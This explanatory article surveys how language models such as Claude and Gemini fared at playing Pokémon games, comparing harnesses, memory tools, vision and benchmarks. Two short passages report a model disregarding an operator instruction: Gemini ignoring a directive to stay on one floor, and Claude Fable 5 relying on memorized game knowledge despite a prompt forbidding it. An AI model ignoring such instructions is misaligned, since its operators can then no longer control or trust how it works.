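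*Research Notes* also supports him. It compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, using much the same software for each. All three acted on mistakes in their own history even when the screen contradicted them. In Professor Oak's laboratory, o3 recorded the position of the first Pokémon a few tiles off and searched the wrong spot for hundreds of actions. Claude made such errors too, but was noticeably better at occasionally stopping to call its earlier claims nonsense. The author thought this might be its greatest strength.

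Hershey and Bradshaw disagreed most about how much was still missing. Bradshaw suspected that models would need a new paradigm before they could manage long tasks like this one. Hershey told Engadget that a "small, tiny set of skills" might be enough for Claude to beat the game. He had explained to MLOps Community that a model is useless for filling in a spreadsheet if it can't reliably click on the right cell, but can suddenly do the whole job once it learns that skill.

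## What happened when the software or the model was changed

If Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent days in Mt. Moon because it saw badly and kept bad notes, a harness with better maps and notes should shorten its stay. *Research Notes* reports a small attempt to build such a harness in April 2025 by watching Claude, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 play and adding whatever seemed likely to help.

### Small repairs to the basic harness

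| Change | Effect on play |
|---|---|
| Navigator | Claude rarely used it, though it sometimes got Claude past a small obstacle |
| Coordinates printed on the screenshot | Claude got better at telling the navigator where to go |
| Labels that the model attaches to places on the map | Small but immediate benefit |
| Colored boxes on tiles already visited | Slight benefit |
| Advice to search mazes "depth-first" | A credible search of Viridian Forest, abandoned just short of the exit |
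| Colors marking blocked and open tiles | Fewer imaginary buildings |
| Text maps drawn by the model | Probably did more harm than good |

With the labels, Claude stopped forgetting that it had already seen a Pokémon Center. But it used them only after a lot of coaching in the system prompt, including an instruction to label every door and staircase it had just gone through. It occasionally labeled bare ground as an entrance, which could distract it for hundreds of actions.

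The colored boxes barely affected where Claude walked until the prompt used the term "depth-first search". This is a programmer's method for mazes in which you follow one path to its end, then go back to the last fork and try another. Claude evidently already knew this sensible way to explore, but didn't use it until someone named it.

The models couldn't make usable text maps even when the harness took the correct wall positions from the game's memory instead of a screenshot. This suggests that trouble reading images doesn't explain all of their failures.

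Without the line of text naming the current location, the models made up a location and acted on it. Even when they had the line, they sometimes said it was wrong, and only a stern warning that it came straight from the game's memory stopped this.

The trial was very small. Typically, 2,000 steps were enough to choose a first Pokémon and reach the next town, or to make a decent attempt at Viridian Forest. The author gives no count of runs with and without each change, so the effects in the table are one person's impressions. The author still hoped to see Mt. Moon. Because of Claude's poor vision, the author wouldn't rank it above Gemini, but wasn't convinced that Gemini was meaningfully better on the same software.

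### Gemini finishes Pokémon Blue

By then, Gemini had overtaken Claude on a different stream. Joel Zhang, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, had Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon Blue, which is almost the same game as Red. According to Bradshaw's *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, on 19 April Gemini was nearly twice as far into the game as Claude after about 68,000 actions, less than a third of Claude's total. Gemini finished the game in early May, after 106,505 actions and 813 hours.

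Zhang's harness gave Gemini much more help with navigation. It kept a map that filled in as Gemini explored, and put a text version in the prompt. It also labeled individual tiles, including doors, ladders and cave entrances. In *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), Zhang defends the map on the grounds that people build mental maps as they play and language models can't yet do so. In Mt. Moon, such a map would have recorded much of what Claude had to write down for itself and kept getting wrong.

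On 14 April, Zhang added a pathfinder, another instance of Gemini that plans a route by working through a search algorithm in its reasoning. Gemini used it to solve a maze in the Team Rocket Hideout, a villains' base in the middle of the game. Bradshaw thought Claude's navigator was arguably the better tool, since it reliably walks to any valid tile. One of his commenters disagreed because Gemini's pathfinder could plan a route beyond the current screen, even halfway across a map Gemini had already explored. The commenter seems right, at least about caves. On a return visit, Gemini might need only a turn or two to cross a maze that took Claude all day, and the shorter trip also gave Gemini less time to forget why it was going there.

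Gemini had a critic too, which reviewed its play every 25 turns and suggested what to do next from its own memory of the game. Another instance specialized in the boulder puzzles of Victory Road, the last cave before the end of the game. The Decoder, a news site, reports that Gemini itself chose when to use the pathfinder or the boulder specialist.

Zhang kept changing the harness while Gemini played. For instance, he edited the prompt to discourage Gemini from planning routes between floors, because it was making things up. He says he gave only one specific hint, that Gemini had to talk to a certain character twice. Bradshaw reports that Gemini disregarded another instruction, which was to stay on one floor of the hideout and solve the maze there.

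So Gemini's win doesn't show which model is better. Zhang asked viewers not to treat his stream as a benchmark, and when someone asked why Gemini was doing so much better, he credited his framework. Even the Google manager who announced Gemini's lead mentioned that it used a different harness. A commenter complained that Bradshaw was attacking a claim nobody had made, and said that getting so far with fairly light software was a win anyway. It was, but both Gemini and Zhang's software contributed, and one run can't show how much each mattered.

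The stream continued after the credits, and Gemini got lost in Mt. Moon. A viewer suspected that the completed map was now a handicap, because it had no unexplored areas left for Gemini to head toward.

A longer record of play could also hinder a model. Google's report on Gemini 2.5, quoted in *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025), found that Gemini tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans once its context grew well past 100,000 tokens. Claude similarly favored the places its notes mentioned most often.

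Zhang then started again with the improved harness and promised not to intervene unless a limitation of the system left Gemini completely stuck. *SpeedrunBench* (2026), a paper on a newer set of game tests, gives Gemini's time as 406.5 hours "over two attempts". This is probably the later run alone, since the first took 813 hours. If so, the run with the finished harness took about half as long, although Zhang had also moved to a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

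### The same model with different software

A year later, Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a much cleaner comparison in *Continual Harness*. They tested three versions of Gemini 3 on Pokémon Emerald, a later game in the series, running each with different harnesses. The minimal harness gave the model screenshots, a text map of the visible area and button controls, but no lasting memory. In the self-revising harness, the model regularly reread its recent play and rewrote its own prompt, notes and tools.

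The strongest version, Pro, reached 98% of 31 milestones with the minimal harness, at a median cost of $215. With the self-revising harness it reached all of them for $130. The weakest version, Flash-Lite, reached 20% with the minimal harness and only 3% to 13% when it could revise its own harness.

Additional software therefore reduced the cost of running a strong model but made a weak model perform worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have had the same problem as the weak model when it deleted its notes on Mt. Moon after Hershey gave it memory files to manage. The result also fits Mills's forecast about additional software.

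### From Opus 4 to Opus 4.7

Hershey relaunched his stream on 22 May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. He had replaced the collection of memory files with a single file, which he considered much better. Opus 4 still won only the same three badges. Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 did no better, although the newer models took less time to reach the places where they got stuck. They spent months at the Team Rocket Hideout and Erika's gym, the fourth in the game.

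Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, got past both. It also crossed Mt. Moon in about 1,000 steps, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had needed many thousands. Hershey had made some changes for Opus 4.5, such as support for traveling over water and clearer marking of the hideout's spinning floor tiles. None of those would help in Mt. Moon, so the improvement there probably came mostly from the model.

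Opus 4.5 went on to win all eight badges, but it also got stuck for long stretches, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet had in Mt. Moon. It spent about 50,000 steps in Silph Co., an office tower, because it treated items on the ground as worthless and the key it needed was one of them. It then took 112,000 steps to get through a ruined mansion, where it couldn't work out which switches moved which barriers. At 230,000 steps it was stuck in Victory Road, and the two buildings had accounted for about 70% of those steps.

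Claude Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps and then stayed there for months. Claude Opus 4.7 got through it and finished the game in May 2026, after a few attempts at the final battles. After narrowly losing to the last opponent, it bought healing items before trying again. A viewer who had followed the stream for the whole year thought that Opus 4.7 was smarter than earlier models, though not by a large margin, and that small improvements had finally added up to a win.

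### Which faults faded

Vision improved most noticeably. Opus 4.5 no longer had trouble finding doors and recognized gyms and Pokémon Centers as soon as they appeared. Opus 4.7 could make out the trees that Cut removes, though it didn't always identify them as trees it could cut.

Later models also made better use of notes. 3.7 wrote a lot down but seemed to read it back only by chance, while Opus 4.5 could usually repeat any route it had recorded. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (Qingze Hu, 2026) cites an example from an Anthropic post on harness design. After 14,000 steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was stuck in the second town and had 31 files, including two nearly identical notes on caterpillar Pokémon. After the same number of steps, Opus 4.6 had three badges and ten files sorted into folders, including a list of lessons from its own failures.

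Loops also got shorter for the same reason, since a model that keeps track of recent events can notice them repeating. They still happened, though. Opus 4.5 spent four days, about 8,000 steps, walking around the top of Erika's gym, trying to get through the walls and even to cut through the roof. It gave up, completed the hideout, and found the right tree almost immediately when it came back.

The models still depended on their notes, and one false entry could set them back by days. Opus 4.6 once wrote a useful description of the floor switches in Victory Road, then deleted it while tidying its memory. The models also still planned poorly. On its first visit to the Safari Zone, Opus 4.5 left behind an item that it needed to finish the game, although it had mentioned the item earlier. It had to go back for the item much later, but it used its notes to get there quickly.

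### Did Claude see the switch?

To get through Victory Road, the player has to push boulders onto switches in the floor. The year-long viewer thought Opus 4.5 and 4.6 got stuck because they couldn't see the switches. Opus 4.6 solved its first boulder puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach.

Another viewer disputed this. Opus 4.6 had described the switch as an unusual tile and sometimes suggested that it might be a switch, but at other times it dismissed the tile as an item or floor decoration. It also rarely thought to look for the right tile before pushing the boulder around. On this account, poor visual memory contributed, but Claude failed mainly at reasoning and strategy, since someone who needs a target for a boulder should suspect the one tile that looks different.

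The second viewer is more convincing about Opus 4.6, because a model that describes a tile must have picked up something about it from the image. But sight and reasoning may not be fully separate. Opus 4.5 once walked past the tree at Erika's gym while looking for an open path, then spotted it minutes later after giving up on the path. It also mistook a gray wall for an elevator while searching for one. What these models saw seems to have depended on what they were looking for, and the same could be true of the exits 3.7 saw in the walls of Mt. Moon.

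### What else changed before the win

Hershey gave Opus 4.7 tools for zooming in on parts of the screen and saving screenshots. Neither seems to have been decisive, since Opus 4.7 could see the switches without zooming. He also let it press A several times in one step during conversations and menus, so its step counts are hard to compare with earlier ones. A commenter suspected that Opus 4.7 would do worse than Opus 4.6 if measured by button presses.

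Other changes made the game harder for the model. Hershey had removed the critic, some visual hints and some general advice. Nobody has published a run of an older Claude on the newest harness, so the net effect of the changes is unknown.

Opus 4.7 was also lucky. Earlier Claude models often used the move Dig to escape a cave when they got confused, which reset the cave's puzzles. When Opus 4.7 found the item that teaches Dig, none of its six Pokémon could learn the move, and it later threw the item away. One viewer thought this removed a serious danger. Another thought Dig would only have wasted time, because Opus 4.7 could solve the puzzles again from its notes.

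All the models had text about Pokémon Red in their training data, but they didn't recall the same facts. Gemini got past the point where 3.7 was stuck partly because it recalled that the way out of Cerulean City is through a tree on the east side. Later Claude models recalled this too. A reader wondered whether Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 on the game, but nobody offered any evidence. Another reader thought that if the company were going to do that, it would have done so much earlier.

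### FireRed from screenshots alone

In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed, the 2004 remake of Red, with a "minimal, vision-only harness". The model had no maps, navigation aids or information from the game's memory. FireRed includes Mt. Moon, so Fable 5 must have crossed it using only images. The announcement doesn't include the number of attempts or steps, or the cost.

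Hu tested the claim in July with a harness that gave the model only a screenshot and its own notes and summaries. Fable 5 reached Pewter City in 1,381 turns and won the first badge after 1,785, at a cost of $65.40. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had needed at least 5,000 actions to reach the city, with far more help. Hu's run ended at 2,000 turns on the road to Mt. Moon, so it confirms only the beginning of Anthropic's result.

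Hu then read the model's reasoning and found plot details the game had not yet revealed. The model wrote down the name of an item 141 turns before the game mentioned it, although the prompt told it not to rely on memorized knowledge. Fable 5 used the same harness in Pokémon Crystal, which is set mostly in a different region, and failed three times to cross one early route.

Hu concludes that Fable 5 navigates FireRed from memory and uses vision for the details. The evidence that it memorized the plot is strong, but Crystal is a weaker control than it appears, because the test was a single session of 763 turns that ended when the money ran out, and Crystal is also a famous game with many walkthroughs. Memory can't fully explain the FireRed result, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also learned the story of Red and still couldn't find the stairs.

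Hu also uses the harness to tell the model that its notes are its own past guesses. Hu added this after a small model wrote that movement in every direction had failed, then treated the note as true for more than 1,800 turns. Hershey, by contrast, had told 3.7 to rely on its notes.

### The case for a standard test

*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) argues that the famous runs can't be compared with one another. The developers used different games and harnesses, and "steps", "actions" and "turns" have no shared definition. The paper proposes a standard test instead, which covers Pokémon Emerald from the start to the first gym leader, with 15 milestones and a clock that keeps running while the model thinks.

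Five models ran on the same harness. Gemini 3 Flash was fastest, averaging about 2 hours 24 minutes, compared with 1 hour 22 minutes for an average person. Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished every time, but its runs took anywhere from under six and a half hours to almost 21, so one run took three times as long as another with the same model, game and software. By comparison, the ten-hour difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two stays in Mt. Moon looks quite ordinary.

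The paper says the streams had no explicit way to evaluate their own decisions, but both 3.7 and Gemini had critics that did this. It also says frontier models make effectively no progress in Emerald without a harness for perception, memory and planning. But two months later, in *Continual Harness*, Gemini 3 Pro reached 98% of the milestones with a text map and almost nothing else.

A shared test also has to be short enough to run many times. *SpeedrunBench* points out that its test covers only Pokémon. The test also ends at the first badge, before a model has had to keep its notes accurate for days.
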